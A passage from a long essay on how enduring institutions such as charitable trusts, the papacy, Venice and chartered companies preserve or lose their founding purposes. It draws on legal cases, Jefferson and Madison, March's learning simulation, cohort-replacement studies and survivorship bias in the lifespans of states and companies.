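English kings and lords worried about gifts of land to monasteries because the gifts cost them money. A lord collected payments when a tenant died, controlled the land while an heir was a child, and took it back if the family died out. A monastery never died or left a child as heir, so a lord whose tenant gave it land lost this income permanently. Lawyers said that the land had passed into *mortmain*, or "dead hand". In 1279 Edward I's Statute of Mortmain banned such gifts to religious bodies, and in 1391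 Parliament extended the ban to towns and guilds. But kings sold exemptions, so the ban worked more like a system of paid licences. An Act of 1736 was instead meant to protect families from deathbed gifts, and required anyone giving land to charity to do so by a deed made at least a year before death. Parliament repealed the mortmain laws in 1960.

The mortmain laws limited how much land could enter perpetual endowments, but they did not help when an existing endowment had lost its use. The courts developed a rule for such cases called *cy-près*, which the Law Gazette translates as "as near as possible". If a charity's purpose became impossible or impracticable, a court could direct the money to a similar purpose. Thomas Betton, for example, left a fortune in the 1720s partly to ransom British slaves held in Turkey and North Africa. By the nineteenth century there were none left to ransom,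 and the courts gave the money to schools.

Parliament later relaxed the rule. Under the Charities Act 2011, a court can also change a gift's purpose when the original one is no longer a suitable and effective use of the money. The court must consider the spirit of the gift, how close the new purpose is to the old one, and what would be useful in present conditions. These considerations can conflict, as they did in the National Fund case.

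### The National Fund, 1928 to 2023

In 1927 Gaspard Farrer, a retired partner in Barings bank, anonymously gave about £500,000 towards paying off Britain's national debt, which had grown enormously during the First World War. Winston Churchill, then chancellor of the exchequer, praised the donor's "clear-sighted patriotism".

The deed of 9 January 1928 required Barings to invest the money and let it grow until it could pay off the whole debt, alone or together with other funds. Serle Court's *Attorney General v Zedra Fiduciary Services Ltd* notes that a special Act allowed the income to accumulate indefinitely. The trustees could also pay part of the fund towards the debt early. Other people added gifts. The largest, according to a 2020 judgment published by The National Archives, was more than £400,000 left by Lord Dalziel, who died in 1935.

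The fund grew to £600 million, but by October 2021 the debt was about £2,277 billion, nearly 3,800 times as much. Waiting was never going to meet the condition for paying out the whole fund. In 2018 the Attorney General, who is responsible for protecting charities in court, began a case to release the money. A descendant of one of Farrer's sisters represented the people who might inherit if the trust had failed. In 2020 the High Court rejected the heirs' claim and held that it could redirect the fund.

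The Attorney General wanted to use all of the money to reduce the national debt at once, but the trustee, by then a company called Zedra, wanted to support existing charities or set up a new one. In January 2022 the judge chose the Attorney General's plan. Civil Society's *National Fund's £600m will not go to charity, judge decides* (2022) reports that he wanted to respect "the spirit of the gift", although he accepted that the payment would barely reduce the debt. The Court of Appeal upheld his decision in 2023, according to Civil Society's *Appeal to redistribute National Fund's £600m to charities fails* (2023).

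This case raised the same problem as the ferry and the bridge. If Farrer's purpose was to reduce the debt, the Attorney General's plan was faithful to it. If he wanted to benefit the country and chose the debt as the means, a large permanent charity would probably have served him better. Picton's *Decision on the National Fund is a missed opportunity* calls the result a waste of charity money, and its point about the practical effect is hard to rebut. But the deed mentioned the debt repeatedly, and the court had to give up only the part of Farrer's plan that had become impossible, paying off the whole debt.

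The law firm Mills & Reeve defends the ruling on other grounds. It argues that a court should not question the wisdom of a valid gift, because donors may give less if they see judges override earlier donors' instructions.

### Whether the dead may bind the living

Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot, later France's finance minister, attacked perpetual foundations in a 1757 *Encyclopédie* article. He thought founders overestimated their ability to foresee what society would need, and that administrators went on drawing their salaries after losing the founder's enthusiasm. *Turgot, the Fondations and the question of social needs* describes two of his economic objections, that foundations locked up capital and that their charity encouraged idleness. Turgot wrote that if everyone who had ever lived had kept a tomb, the living would have to knock the tombs down to find land to farm. He judged foundations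 only by their usefulness to the public, and concluded that a government could redirect or abolish old ones.

His argument for revising old foundations is strong, but a government short of money could use it to justify taking their property. In November 1789 France's revolutionary assembly put the Church's property at the nation's disposal, largely because the state could not pay its debts.

Two months earlier Thomas Jefferson, the American minister in Paris, had tried to calculate how long one generation could bind another. His letter to James Madison of 6 September 1789, reproduced by the University of Chicago Press, starts from the principle that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Jefferson argued that a person's share of the land returns to society at death, so he cannot burden it afterwards. A generation has no more rights than the individuals in it, he reasoned, so it cannot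 bind the next one.

To find out when a generation's authority ended, Jefferson used a mortality table by the French naturalist Buffon, which listed 23,994 deaths by age. He imagined a society in which that many people were born every year and died at the ages in the table. It would always have 348,417 members over 21, and half of those alive on any given day would be dead 18 years and 8 months later, which he rounded up to 19 years. By then newcomers would have replaced that half, and the people who made a law would be about to lose their majority. Jefferson concluded that every constitution and law "naturally expires at the end of 19. years". He applied the principle to endowments too, including land given in perpetuity to churches, hospitals and colleges.

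The number depends on Jefferson's assumptions. Newcomers would become a majority sooner in a growing population and later where people live longer. Jefferson anticipated the objection that the living can always repeal a law they dislike. He replied that factions and private interests can block a repeal, whereas a law that expires needs fresh support to continue.

Madison disagreed, replying in February 1790 that some debts pay for things that benefit later generations, who can fairly help to repay them. He argued that if all laws had an expiry date, property would lose value as the date approached and factions would fight over what came next. He also thought that people who leave a law in place can be taken to accept it. Otherwise, even majority rule would not bind anyone who came of age after the majority had agreed to it.

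Jefferson's principle fits public debts better than endowments, because a founder leaves later generations a gift rather than a debt. But land is limited, so when a large part of a region's revenue goes to purposes the dead have chosen, the living have less for their own.

John Stuart Mill, the English philosopher, took a position between these. In an 1833 essay on corporation and church property, he argued that a founder's instructions deserve respect for about as long as a sensible person can see ahead. After that, Parliament could redirect the money, though it should compensate people whose livelihoods depended on the old arrangement. Returning to the subject in 1869, he thought opinion had swung too far against endowments. He defended them because they could pay for kinds of education that neither the market nor the government would support, and because a society that relied on those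 two alone would try fewer new ideas.

### Who may amend the purpose

Defenders of strict deeds usually argue that fewer people would found anything without secure promises. Kuran's evidence supports part of this. In seventeenth-century Bursa, where officials thought their property was fairly safe from confiscation, few of them set up family waqfs. People elsewhere used waqfs because they trusted them to protect their property. This shows that founders wanted security against a ruler who might take the property, but not necessarily that they needed a purpose nobody could ever change. English donors kept founding charities for centuries while courts used cy-près to redirect failed gifts, so a limited power of this kind does not seem to deter many people.

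An endowment's purpose can become useless if nobody may amend it, but anyone allowed to amend it could also betray it. Olivi faced the same difficulty when he tried to put papal decrees beyond the reach of later popes. It would be greater for an AI enforcing a fixed constitution, since waqf caretakers could at least look for a sympathetic judge. English law reduces the risk of betrayal by requiring a trustee who wants to change a charity's purpose to persuade somebody else. In the National Fund case, independent judges decided and gave reasons, and the losing side could appeal, but the Attorney General belonged to the government whose debt the money would reduce.

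## How the replacement of members both corrects and corrupts

When a court changes a charity's purpose, historians can read the judgment. But a purpose can also change without a record, because each generation of members explains the work to the next and gets some of it slightly wrong. An institution that outlives its members goes through this many times.

### Copying a purpose 266 times

By the Vatican's count, Leo XIV is the 267th pope, so the office has changed hands 266 times. Suppose each pope passed on 99 per cent of the purpose he had received, and nobody recovered the rest. The share left today would be 0.99^266, or about 7 per cent. If each had passed on 99.9 per cent, about 77 per cent would remain.

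The number of handovers matters as well as their quality. If each ruler passed on 99 per cent of an institution's purpose to the next, half of it would be gone after 69 handovers. Popes have reigned for about seven and a half years on average, so they would reach that point in roughly five centuries. Monarchs who reigned for twenty years each would take almost fourteen centuries. These figures are only an illustration, since nobody can measure a purpose in percentages.

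The least realistic assumption is that nobody recovers what has gone missing. Franciscans had a written Rule to read aloud, a judge could compare a caretaker's conduct with the founder's deed, and reformers in many institutions have gone back to old texts and rituals to complain about new habits. Suppose each new officeholder recovered a tenth of whatever his predecessors had lost. At 99 per cent, the total loss would then level off at about 8 per cent, however many handovers followed. Mediocre copying with a little repair does better in the long run than copying ten times as accurate with none. (Engineers could restore an AI exactly from a stored copy, which no human institution can do with its founders.)

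Whether the errors are random also matters. A warden who misremembers the founder's deed may be too strict or too lax, and the next warden's mistake may cancel his. But if wardens profit from laxness, they will all err on the lax side, so their mistakes won't cancel out.

The arithmetic also counts every departure from the original as a loss. Newcomers sometimes know something that the institution has wrong.

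### March's simulated organisation

James March's *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991) uses a computer simulation to study what newcomers contribute to an organisation. Outside the organisation is a reality with 30 features, each set to 1 or −1. The 50 members can't observe this reality directly, but each holds a belief about every feature, recorded as 1, −1, or 0 for no opinion. The organisation also has a *code*, March's word for the beliefs contained in its rules, procedures and training, which can't observe reality directly either. At the start, the members' beliefs are random and the code is blank.

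In each round, the members first learn from the code. Wherever the code has an entry that differs from a member's belief, he adopts it with probability *p*₁, the rate of socialisation. The code then changes to match the members whose beliefs are more accurate than its own. If most of these members disagree with the code's entry on a feature, the entry stays unchanged that round with probability (1 − *p*₂)^*k*, where *p*₂ is the code's learning rate and *k* is the number of these members who disagree with the entry minus the number who agree. If *p*₂ is 0.5 and *k* is 3, the entry has a one in eight chance of staying unchanged.

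March ran each version of the model 80 times. When the members and reality both stayed the same, everyone ended up with the same beliefs, some of them false. Learning then stopped permanently, because the code could improve only by taking in members' beliefs that differed from its own. Slow socialisation left the organisation better informed because members kept their unusual opinions long enough to improve the code. The most accurate codes were those that changed quickly while members adopted them slowly.

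He then added turnover. In each round, every member had a probability *p*₃ of leaving and being replaced by a recruit with random beliefs. More turnover made the code less accurate after 20 rounds if members absorbed it slowly, but moderate turnover made it more accurate if they absorbed it quickly (*p*₁ = 0.9).

This is surprising because the recruits know less than the people they replace. But most of what a veteran knows is already in the code, so the organisation loses little when he goes. A recruit is wrong about many things but occasionally right where the code is wrong, and the organisation can then correct the code. In March's words, the gains from recruits "come from their diversity".

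Turnover mattered most when reality changed. March gave each feature a 2 per cent chance of flipping in each round and set both learning rates at 0.5. Without turnover, the code became more accurate at first, then steadily less accurate until it was no better than chance. The members had come to agree with the code and with one another, so nobody could correct it. When each member had a 10 per cent chance of leaving in each round, the code stayed moderately accurate throughout. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which later extended the model to include more features of real organisations, also found that a low rate of turnover helps.

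The model makes this look easier than it is. The code copies members who are better informed, whereas a real institution has to guess who they are and may listen to whoever is senior instead. The model also draws recruits at random, and March warned that recruits who already resembled the code would do much less good. He also noticed a conflict of interest, since a member does best with a permanent post in an organisation where other people come and go. He expected members to seek tenure for themselves and restrict it for others, which is close to what the Venetian families did in 1297.

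The simulation also models knowledge of the world, not loyalty to a purpose. It supports turnover as a remedy for rigidity when circumstances have changed and the rules have not. It gives no reason to expect that newcomers will protect the founders' intentions, and the freedom to correct mistaken rules also lets them discard good ones.

### Changing minds or changing people

In 1972 more than 40 per cent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later the view had become so rare that the General Social Survey, which regularly asks Americans about their opinions, stopped asking about it. Vaisey (2023), in *Cohorts and Cultural Change*, attributes about 85 per cent of the change to replacement, in which people who held the view died and younger people with other views took their place, rather than to people changing their minds.

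In 2016, the sociologists Stephen Vaisey and Omar Lizardo compared the two explanations across many questions from the same survey, trying to separate the effect of when people were born from the effect of when they answered. When people were born generally mattered more, which suggests that people form their outlook early and mostly keep it. But each round of the survey questioned different people, so the data could not show whether any individual had changed.

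Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used panels, run between 2006 and 2014, that surveyed the same adults three times over four years. If a person has changed her mind, her second answer should predict her third better than her first does. If she has a settled view but sometimes wavers or ticks the wrong box, her first two answers should predict the third equally well. They measured this with φ, the weight given to the second answer in predicting the third. It is 0.5 if the first two answers are equally useful and approaches 1 if only the second matters.

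For most of the 183 questions and scales they tested, φ was between 0.5 and 0.6. One question asked whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 gave a different answer the second time. If all these changes had been temporary, about half of the 257 would have given the new answer again in the third survey. In fact 147 did, about 18 more, so fewer than 1 per cent of the whole group seemed to have changed their minds for good. The same was true of most questions, and about 40 per cent showed no lasting change at all. Gay rights was the main exception, at a time when political leaders were publicly changing their positions.

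Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, reanalysed the same panels with a different statistical method. A model of settled views fitted best in 71 per cent of cases and a model of lasting change in 16 per cent; the rest were inconclusive. Only three questions showed lasting change in every panel, and one was whether there was a gun in the home. The gun result is some reassurance that the method works, since a gun stays in the home until someone removes it.

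Four years is a short time in which to change one's mind. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, used six longer-running studies and found that adults do make lasting changes on most questions, but small ones, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations over ten years. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, then measured how much these changes matter. Across 609 questions from five countries, changes during the surveys accounted for less than 10 per cent, on average, of the lasting differences in people's answers. The rest already existed when the surveys began.

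The split is more even in fiction. *Cohort Succession Explains Most Change in Literary Culture* (Underwood, Kiley and colleagues, 2022) examined 10,830 works published from 1880 to 1999 and attributed 54.7 per cent of the change over time to the arrival of new generations of authors. *Rising Educational Divides in Attitudes* (Kratz) complicates the survey evidence. It found, in German data on worries about immigration, that growing divisions between successive generations can hide divisions that grow as people get older. Replacement is still the better default explanation for slow changes in values, but it is not the only one.

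Edelmann and colleagues expect the same to hold inside organisations, parties and professions. This is plausible, but their data come from surveys of general populations. If they are right, appointing new members usually changes an institution faster than persuading the old ones. An institution can also replace its members much faster than a society replaces its population. Jefferson's mortality table implied that a country needs almost nineteen years to replace half its adults, while Pope Francis appointed four-fifths of the cardinals who elected his successor in twelve years.

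Replacement does not ensure that the new opinions are better. Americans who wanted to ban interracial marriage were replaced by people who did not, but a generation that values free speech can die out in the same way.

### Michels and the leaders who choose their successors

Unlike a society, which cannot choose its next generation, an institution usually chooses its recruits. In *Political Parties* (1911), the sociologist Robert Michels argued that the people who run an organisation will come to control who joins them. He concentrated on socialist parties and trade unions, especially in Germany, because they believed in equality. If even they ended up under the rule of a few, he reasoned, other large organisations would too.

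Michels argued that thousands of party members cannot meet to decide everything, so they elect officials. The officials learn the rules and the finances and run the party newspaper, until the members can hardly manage without them. Most members are glad to leave the work to someone else. An official who was once a factory worker does not want to go back to the factory, so he defends his post and the organisation that pays for it. He becomes wary of anything that might provoke the government into banning the party, even if the party exists to challenge the government. Michels summed this up as "Who says organization, says oligarchy", and called it an iron law.

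Michels thought new leaders seldom drive out the old ones. Instead, the old leaders absorb promising critics by giving them a job and a share of the responsibility. An organisation can therefore replace all its leaders over thirty years without getting much of the benefit March found, because each recruit first had to become acceptable to the incumbents.

In August 1914 the German Social Democrats in parliament voted to fund the war, after years of resolutions against militarism. The vote is weak evidence that the leaders had betrayed ordinary members, because many of those members supported the war too. It does seem to fit Michels in one respect, since the leaders feared that the government would suppress the party.

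The best-known counterexample is the International Typographical Union, the North American printers' union studied in *Union Democracy* (1956) by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman. Its two organised parties had competed for decades, and the opposition regularly defeated sitting officers. Officers earned little more than skilled printers, so losing an election was not a disaster. Printers often worked at night and spent their free time together in clubs that the leadership did not control, where critics could organise.

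One such union shows that Michels's iron law has exceptions. It is weaker evidence that he was wrong about most organisations, and Lipset and his colleagues thought the printers' circumstances unusual. The case suggests looking at whether leaders can bear to lose office and whether their critics can meet without permission.

### Weber on what happens after the founder

Michels described officials who protect their jobs. Max Weber, the German sociologist who had encouraged Michels's work, described a similar change that can begin with devotion to a leader. In *Economy and Society*, published after he died in 1920, Weber called a leader's authority *charismatic* if it depends on his followers' belief that he has extraordinary gifts. A prophet or a war hero leads without a salary scale or rulebook. His authority lasts only as long as people believe in him, and his death causes a crisis.

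The followers usually want the movement to continue, partly because they believe in it and partly because they now depend on it to feed their families and give them secure positions. Weber called what follows the routinisation of charisma. The followers may search for a successor with the right signs, as Tibetans do for a new Dalai Lama, or accept someone the leader named, or turn to his children. They may also decide that the gift belongs to an office and passes to each new holder through a ceremony, as in the ordination of priests. The institution then no longer has to find another extraordinary person, and the office can pass to the "unworthy heir" of Leo I's sermon.

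Routine therefore allows the founder's purpose to survive him, but it also gives people who never knew him a livelihood to protect. The change can be very fast, as when the leaders of Francis's order were questioning his Testament within four years of his death. The copying arithmetic assumes that every handover does the same damage, but if Weber is right, the first few matter far more than the two-hundredth.

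### Who replaced whom

The lasting institutions differed widely in how they found new members and how often they needed them.

| Position | Who chose the newcomer | Usual pace |
|---|---|---|
| English monarch | Mainly descent, with Parliament changing the line | Almost 20 years a reign from 1268 to 1797 |
| Pope | Cardinals, whom earlier popes had appointed | About 7.5 years a reign |
| Doge of Venice after 1268 | Nobles, by lot and vote | 6.85 years a reign |
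| Venetian council member after 1323 | Descent from earlier members | A lifetime |
| East India Company director | Shareholders | Yearly elections |
| Caretaker of a waqf | Usually the founder's deed, under a judge's supervision | Varied |

Popes and doges were replaced at almost the same rate, so turnover cannot explain why the Venetians kept control of their doges while the councils lost control of the popes. The difference was that a doge's supervisors were still in office when he died, whereas a general council was seldom in session when a pope died.

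The East India Company was the most open of these bodies, because anyone with enough money could buy shares and vote. New shareholders brought in many new interests and made it easier for the Company to drift from its founding purpose. Its policy tended to follow the members who had most to gain, whereas March's code improves because it copies the members who know most.

Venice had the opposite problem. It closed its council to outsiders, and its nobility shrank for lack of recruits. Its new members were the sons of old members and had grown up with the same assumptions. In a waqf, by contrast, it hardly mattered who the new caretaker was or what he knew, because he could not rewrite the deed. In March's terms, the waqf's code had almost stopped learning, so replacing the caretaker could not help it adapt to a changing world.

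Hereditary succession is a poor way to find a capable king, but it has one advantage over election by insiders, which is that it doesn't select heirs for their opinions. A royal heir is therefore more like March's random recruits than a cardinal is, although tutors shape his views from childhood and Parliament barred Catholics from the throne after 1688.

### Machiavelli's return to beginnings

Machiavelli proposed a standard for judging whether turnover corrects an institution or corrupts it (*Discourses*, book 3, chapter 1). He argued that republics and religions last longest if something regularly brings them back to their beginnings. Each must have had some good in it at first, he reasoned, or it would not have won its early reputation, and time corrupts that goodness unless somebody renews it.

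The renewal can come from outside. The Romans had grown careless about religion and justice before the Gauls captured their city in about 390 BC, and Machiavelli thought the shock made them return to both. He considered this too dangerous to rely on and preferred a remedy from within, either a law or the example of one outstanding man. Many of his examples are executions of powerful people. The first are the sons of Brutus, a founder of the Roman republic, who were executed for plotting to bring back the kings. Machiavelli wanted no more than ten years between such events, because people forget the punishment and start to break the law. The decree *Frequens* had set the same interval for church councils.

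Machiavelli's religious examples are Francis and Dominic, who each founded an order of friars. He thought that by living in poverty, as Christ had, they revived a religion that had almost died out in people's minds. But the friars also taught ordinary Christians to obey bad prelates and leave it to God to punish them. The prelates, he wrote, then behaved as badly as they could, since they did not fear a punishment they could not see and did not believe in.

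The same chapter contains a more troubling example. The men who governed Florence under the Medici from 1434 to 1494 used to say that they had to retake the state every five years, by which they meant renewing the fear they had inspired when they first took power. This was also a return to beginnings, in this case to their own seizure of the city.

A written text limits this kind of choice but doesn't remove it. Franciscan reformers could point to the Rule's ban on money, but they disagreed about how strictly to live by it. In 1517 Leo X divided the order in two, and within eleven years a third group, the Capuchins, had won papal approval for a stricter life that they believed was closer to what Francis wanted. Where there is no founding text, as with the English Crown, anyone who calls for a return to first principles also has to decide what those principles are.

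Machiavelli's remedy, a return to an institution's beginnings, also works only if those beginnings were good. Returning the East India Company to Elizabeth's charter would not have given Burke what he wanted from it. A Venetian reformer who went back to the earliest elected doges would have found men who tried to hand the office to their sons. The principle most worth restoring, the ban on hereditary princes, came about three centuries after the first election.

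## What the survivors can and cannot prove

Machiavelli and Harrington both studied old institutions to learn how a new one might last, but neither counted the similar institutions that had failed. *Survivorship bias* is the error of drawing lessons only from the institutions that lasted. It is a risk with the Crown, the papacy, Venice and the East India Company, because people study them partly for their age.

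### Seven survivors out of a thousand

Suppose 1,000 institutions begin in the same year, all equally well designed and run, and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of ending in any given year. After *t* years, about 1,000 × 0.995^*t* of them will remain. That is 606 after a century, 82 after five centuries and 7 after a thousand years. Those seven will have survived entirely by luck, but their members will probably credit a prudent founder or an ingenious voting rule.

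Looking for what the seven have in common doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that none of ten customs, such as choosing the head by lot, affected survival, and that each of the thousand tossed a coin to decide whether to adopt each one. The chance that at least six of the seven survivors had adopted a particular custom is 8 in 128, or about 6 per cent. A historian who studied only the survivors would have about a 48 per cent chance of finding at least one custom that six or more of them shared. The records of the other 993 would show that about half of the failures had it too.

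### Do states grow weaker with age?

The example assumes a constant *hazard rate*, the chance that an institution still existing at a given age ends in the next year. In 2011 Samuel Arbesman, a complexity scientist, found this pattern in about forty ancient empires. They lasted roughly 220 years on average, and an empire that had lasted 200 years was as likely to end in the next year as one that had lasted 20.

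In *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, Ciliberti (2025) repeated the exercise with 168 empires from the past five thousand years. Their average lifetime was 298 years, and a constant risk again fitted the data well. With that average, about six of the 168 should last more than a thousand years by luck alone. Ciliberti's five longest-lived empires all did, including Venice, although just over a millennium is a generous estimate of its lifetime. The survival of a few states to that age therefore needs no special explanation. Luck explains less well why Elam, in ancient Iran, and the Pandyan dynasty of southern India each lasted around two thousand years, since the same formula predicts an average of only 0.2 empires that old.

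In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) found instead that a state's risk of ending rose for about two centuries and then stayed roughly level. They used survival analysis to compare the number of states that ended at each age with the number that had lasted to that age. The pattern appeared both in their own database of 324 premodern states and in 291 states from Seshat, a databank that historians and archaeologists maintain. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* compares this with human ageing, in which the risk of death doubles every six or seven years and very few people live past 100. Because the risk for states stops rising, a few can last many times longer than the average.

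These studies disagree partly because they count different things. Ciliberti treated Rome and Byzantium as one empire but each Chinese dynasty as a separate one. His statistical test also shows only that a constant risk is compatible with the data, so it could have missed a moderate rise. In the database that Kemp compiled and Scheffer's team used, described in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (2024), a state's "end" can be anything from the collapse of a whole society to a change of rulers after a coup. Under a strict reading of that definition, the English monarchy could have ended several times. Scheffer's team checked for some of these problems. According to the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025), they used both early and late estimates for disputed dates, and the risk still rose with age when they left out dynasties.

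Short-lived states are also less likely to leave records, which would make young states look safer than they were. This could hide states that ended in their first decade or two, but it could hardly produce a rise in risk that lasts two centuries. Scheffer's evidence for ageing is better than Arbesman's evidence against it because Arbesman had so few empires. But it has little direct bearing on Venice or the papacy, because Kemp excluded city-states and set aside the Venetian Empire and the Papal States, unsure whether they qualified as states or when they began and ended.

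Nobody has established why states would weaken with age. The BBC article cites evidence that early farmers in Europe and the Pueblo peoples of the American Southwest recovered more slowly from shocks as a collapse approached. This suggests they were losing resilience, but Scheffer says in Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) that such data do not exist for most premodern states. He adds that the form of government made very little difference to a state's chances. This counts against Harrington's confidence in constitutions, though broad categories of government are too crude to test something as specific as Venice's electoral procedures.

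*A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires* (Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner, 2026) proposes that the cost of administration grows exponentially until it reverses an empire's expansion. The paper's equation fits the territory of fourteen empires, and the staff of Britain's Colonial Service grew at about the rate it requires, from roughly 1,000 around 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954. But all fourteen empires had risen and then declined, so the sample has survivorship bias in reverse and cannot show whether other empires avoid decline. Roman and colleagues also removed some sudden losses of territory from the data as probable reporting errors.

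### What great age tells us

If the risk of ending is constant, an institution's age does not help predict how much longer it will last. A thousand-year-old republic is as likely to survive the next year as one that began last week. If the risk rises for two centuries and then levels off, the thousand-year-old republic is in more danger than the new one, but in no more danger than a 300-year-old one. A long past is a good sign only if the risk falls with age.

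The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule of thumb which implies that the risk of something ending falls as it ages. As *Theories and Models* explains, he reasoned that there is a 95 per cent chance that we are seeing something in the middle 95 per cent of its life. Its remaining life should then be between one thirty-ninth and thirty-nine times its present age. Harrington believed in 1656 that Venice was a thousand years old, so the rule would have given it between 26 and 39,000 more years. The republic lasted another 141 years, which was within that range, but the range was too wide to be useful.

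Even a falling risk would not show that institutions get stronger as they age. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin 1985) describes a group in which 80 per cent are frail and face a constant 6 per cent risk of death each year, while the rest are robust and face a constant 1 per cent. The group's overall risk falls from 5 per cent to about 2.2 per cent after fifty years because most of the frail members have died, even though no individual's risk has changed.

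The same effect complicates Scheffer's curve. Mixing groups with different constant risks can make the overall risk fall but never rise, so if the data are sound, at least some states became more vulnerable in their first two centuries. The curve then levels off, which is harder to interpret. Each state's risk may have stopped rising, or it may have kept rising while the frailest states ended, leaving a sturdier group.

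If states differed from the start, the oldest ones probably did have some advantage, and it makes sense to ask what it was. It could have been a lagoon that armies found hard to cross rather than a wise constitution.

### Constitutions, companies and abbeys

National constitutions are easier to study than ancient states because they have texts and dates. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found that only half last more than nineteen years, also the limit Jefferson calculated for any law. An earlier stage of the project, described in the University of Illinois' *Well constituted constitutions* (2007), covered some 760 constitutions since 1789 and found that they lasted an average of about ten years in Africa and 12.4 in Latin America. The American constitution alone is a very misleading guide to how long constitutions last.

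In an earlier version of their research, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton identified ambitious leaders as a principal threat to constitutions, along with wars and other crises. They later concluded that design could lower the risk considerably. Constitutions tended to last longer if they were easier to amend, if more groups had a part in them and if they went into more detail. The finding about amendment supports Kuran's criticism of deeds that nobody could change. But a constitution that survives through amendment may end up serving a different purpose, and we cannot tell this from how long it lasted.

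*The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015), one of the largest studies of how long companies last, covers more than 25,000 businesses listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. It counts a company as born when it first reported sales and as dead when it stopped reporting them. Whatever its age or industry, a company had about an even chance of disappearing within ten years. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45 per cent of the deaths, bankruptcy for 4.5 per cent and liquidation for 3.5 per cent. Many of the "dead" businesses therefore carried on inside another company, much as the old East India Company did after 1709.

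The database seems to have survivorship bias, with many companies that failed early left out. Almost no company in it died before 1975, and every one already listed in 1950 lasted at least nineteen years. Daepp and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the years from 1975 onwards, and the result changed little.

They also calculated that, at a constant risk of about 10 per cent a year, about 4,500 of 100 million companies would reach the age of 100 and none would reach 200. Yet several companies in Japan and Europe are much older. Kongo Gumi, reputedly the oldest in the world, dated from 578 and went into liquidation in 2006. Either the risk eventually falls, or a few companies were very different from the rest all along. Companies that old cannot be typical, so advice based on them may not suit an ordinary business.

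Monasteries last far longer. Katja Rost and colleagues (2010) found that Benedictine abbeys in southern Germany and German-speaking Switzerland lasted almost 500 years on average. Only about a quarter closed because of failures by their own monks and abbots, such as mismanagement or poor discipline. Outside events, including the Reformation and the seizure of church property around 1803, ended many of the others. Rost's team credits the abbeys' governance, which included elected abbots, shared values and inspections by outsiders. The study is better evidence than praise for a single famous abbey because its sample includes failures. But the abbeys also had land and legal protection, so measuring how much governance contributed would require comparing them with institutions that had the same advantages but different rules.

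The dates of these closures also show a weakness in the example of the thousand institutions, which assumes that each one's luck is independent of the others'. Venice and Genoa fell in 1797, the Dutch East India Company lost its charter at the end of 1799, and many German abbeys closed in 1803, all in the upheaval that followed the French Revolution. Someone comparing European institutions in 1790 would have counted as survivors many old institutions that had failed fifteen years later.

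### Counterparts that fell short

Comparing Venice with Genoa tests the claim that Venice lasted because of its constitution. Both were Italian maritime republics that grew rich on trade with the eastern Mediterranean. Genoa had a self-governing commune by about 1100 and introduced doges for life in 1339, but rival factions kept driving them out. More than once the city accepted the rule of Milan or France. Even so, the republic lasted until June 1797, a few weeks longer than Venice's.

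The Venetian constitution therefore explains Venice's internal peace better than its long life. Genoa's history supports this. In 1528 the admiral Andrea Doria backed a new constitution that gave doges two-year terms and put the governing families on a single register. The republic still had serious conflicts, especially in the 1570s, but it kept this form of government, with changes, for more than two and a half centuries. Geography could instead explain Venice's better record, because a French or Milanese army could reach Genoa by land.

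Genoa also had an institution that outlasted many of its governments. The Bank of Saint George, which the republic's creditors formed in 1407, managed the public debt and for a time ruled Corsica. It survived until Napoleon's government closed it in 1805. Machiavelli was struck that a city with such unruly politics had such an orderly institution. The bank's members had money at stake whichever faction was in power, and each new government needed to borrow.

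The Dutch East India Company began in 1602 with powers that its English rival acquired only later, including the right to make war and treaties. Its capital also became permanent decades earlier. It still ended 75 years before the English company, so these advantages do not explain why one company outlasted the other. A war with Britain from 1780 to 1784 cut off the Dutch company's trade and left it deep in debt. A new Dutch government took over its management in 1796 and, after the charter lapsed, took on its debts and colonies.

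The English Company had also run out of money, in 1772, but Parliament lent it enough to continue. The two companies' fates depended heavily on the strength of the states behind them. The comparison is more useful for understanding how a company's purpose changes. The Dutch company also began by buying spices and ended up governing territory, mostly in Java. Two separate boards, in different countries and under different charters, made the same change, so it was probably not an accident of London politics or of Robert Clive's character. Both companies had armies, and both found that they could pay for the trade by taxing people or forcing them to deliver crops.

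The Knights Templar are a harder case for anyone who credits survival to discipline. They were one of three large military orders, along with the Hospitallers and the Teutonic Knights, that formed to defend or care for Christians in the Holy Land. All three had vows, a written rule and papal protection, and all three lost their main base when the port of Acre fell in 1291. In 1307 Philip IV of France, who was short of money, arrested the Templars in his kingdom and had them tortured until many confessed to heresy. Pope Clement V dissolved the order in 1312 and gave most of its property to the Hospitallers.

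The Hospitallers had by then conquered Rhodes, and the Teutonic Knights ruled Prussia. Neither was as exposed to the French king as the Templars were, and both survive today, mainly as religious and charitable bodies. Holding their own territory may have saved them. The Hospitallers' tradition of caring for the sick may also have helped, since it was still useful after the crusaders had lost the Holy Land. Three orders are too few to separate these explanations, but they do show that vows, a rule and papal protection did not guarantee survival. Nobody could have learned this from the Hospitallers alone.

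### The Hudson's Bay Company

Until recently, the Hudson's Bay Company was a popular example of how a business can survive for centuries. Charles II chartered it on 2 May 1670 to trade in the lands around Hudson Bay and look for a passage to the Pacific. He also gave it ownership of a vast territory, much of which is now part of Canada. The company traded mainly in furs. In 1869 it agreed to surrender the territory for £300,000 and some land, and it later built department stores across the country.

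In March 2025 the company asked a Canadian court for protection from its creditors, and on 1 June it closed its last stores. The retailer Canadian Tire bought its name, coat of arms and striped design for C$30 million. The corporation that sold them continued to exist in law under a numbered name.

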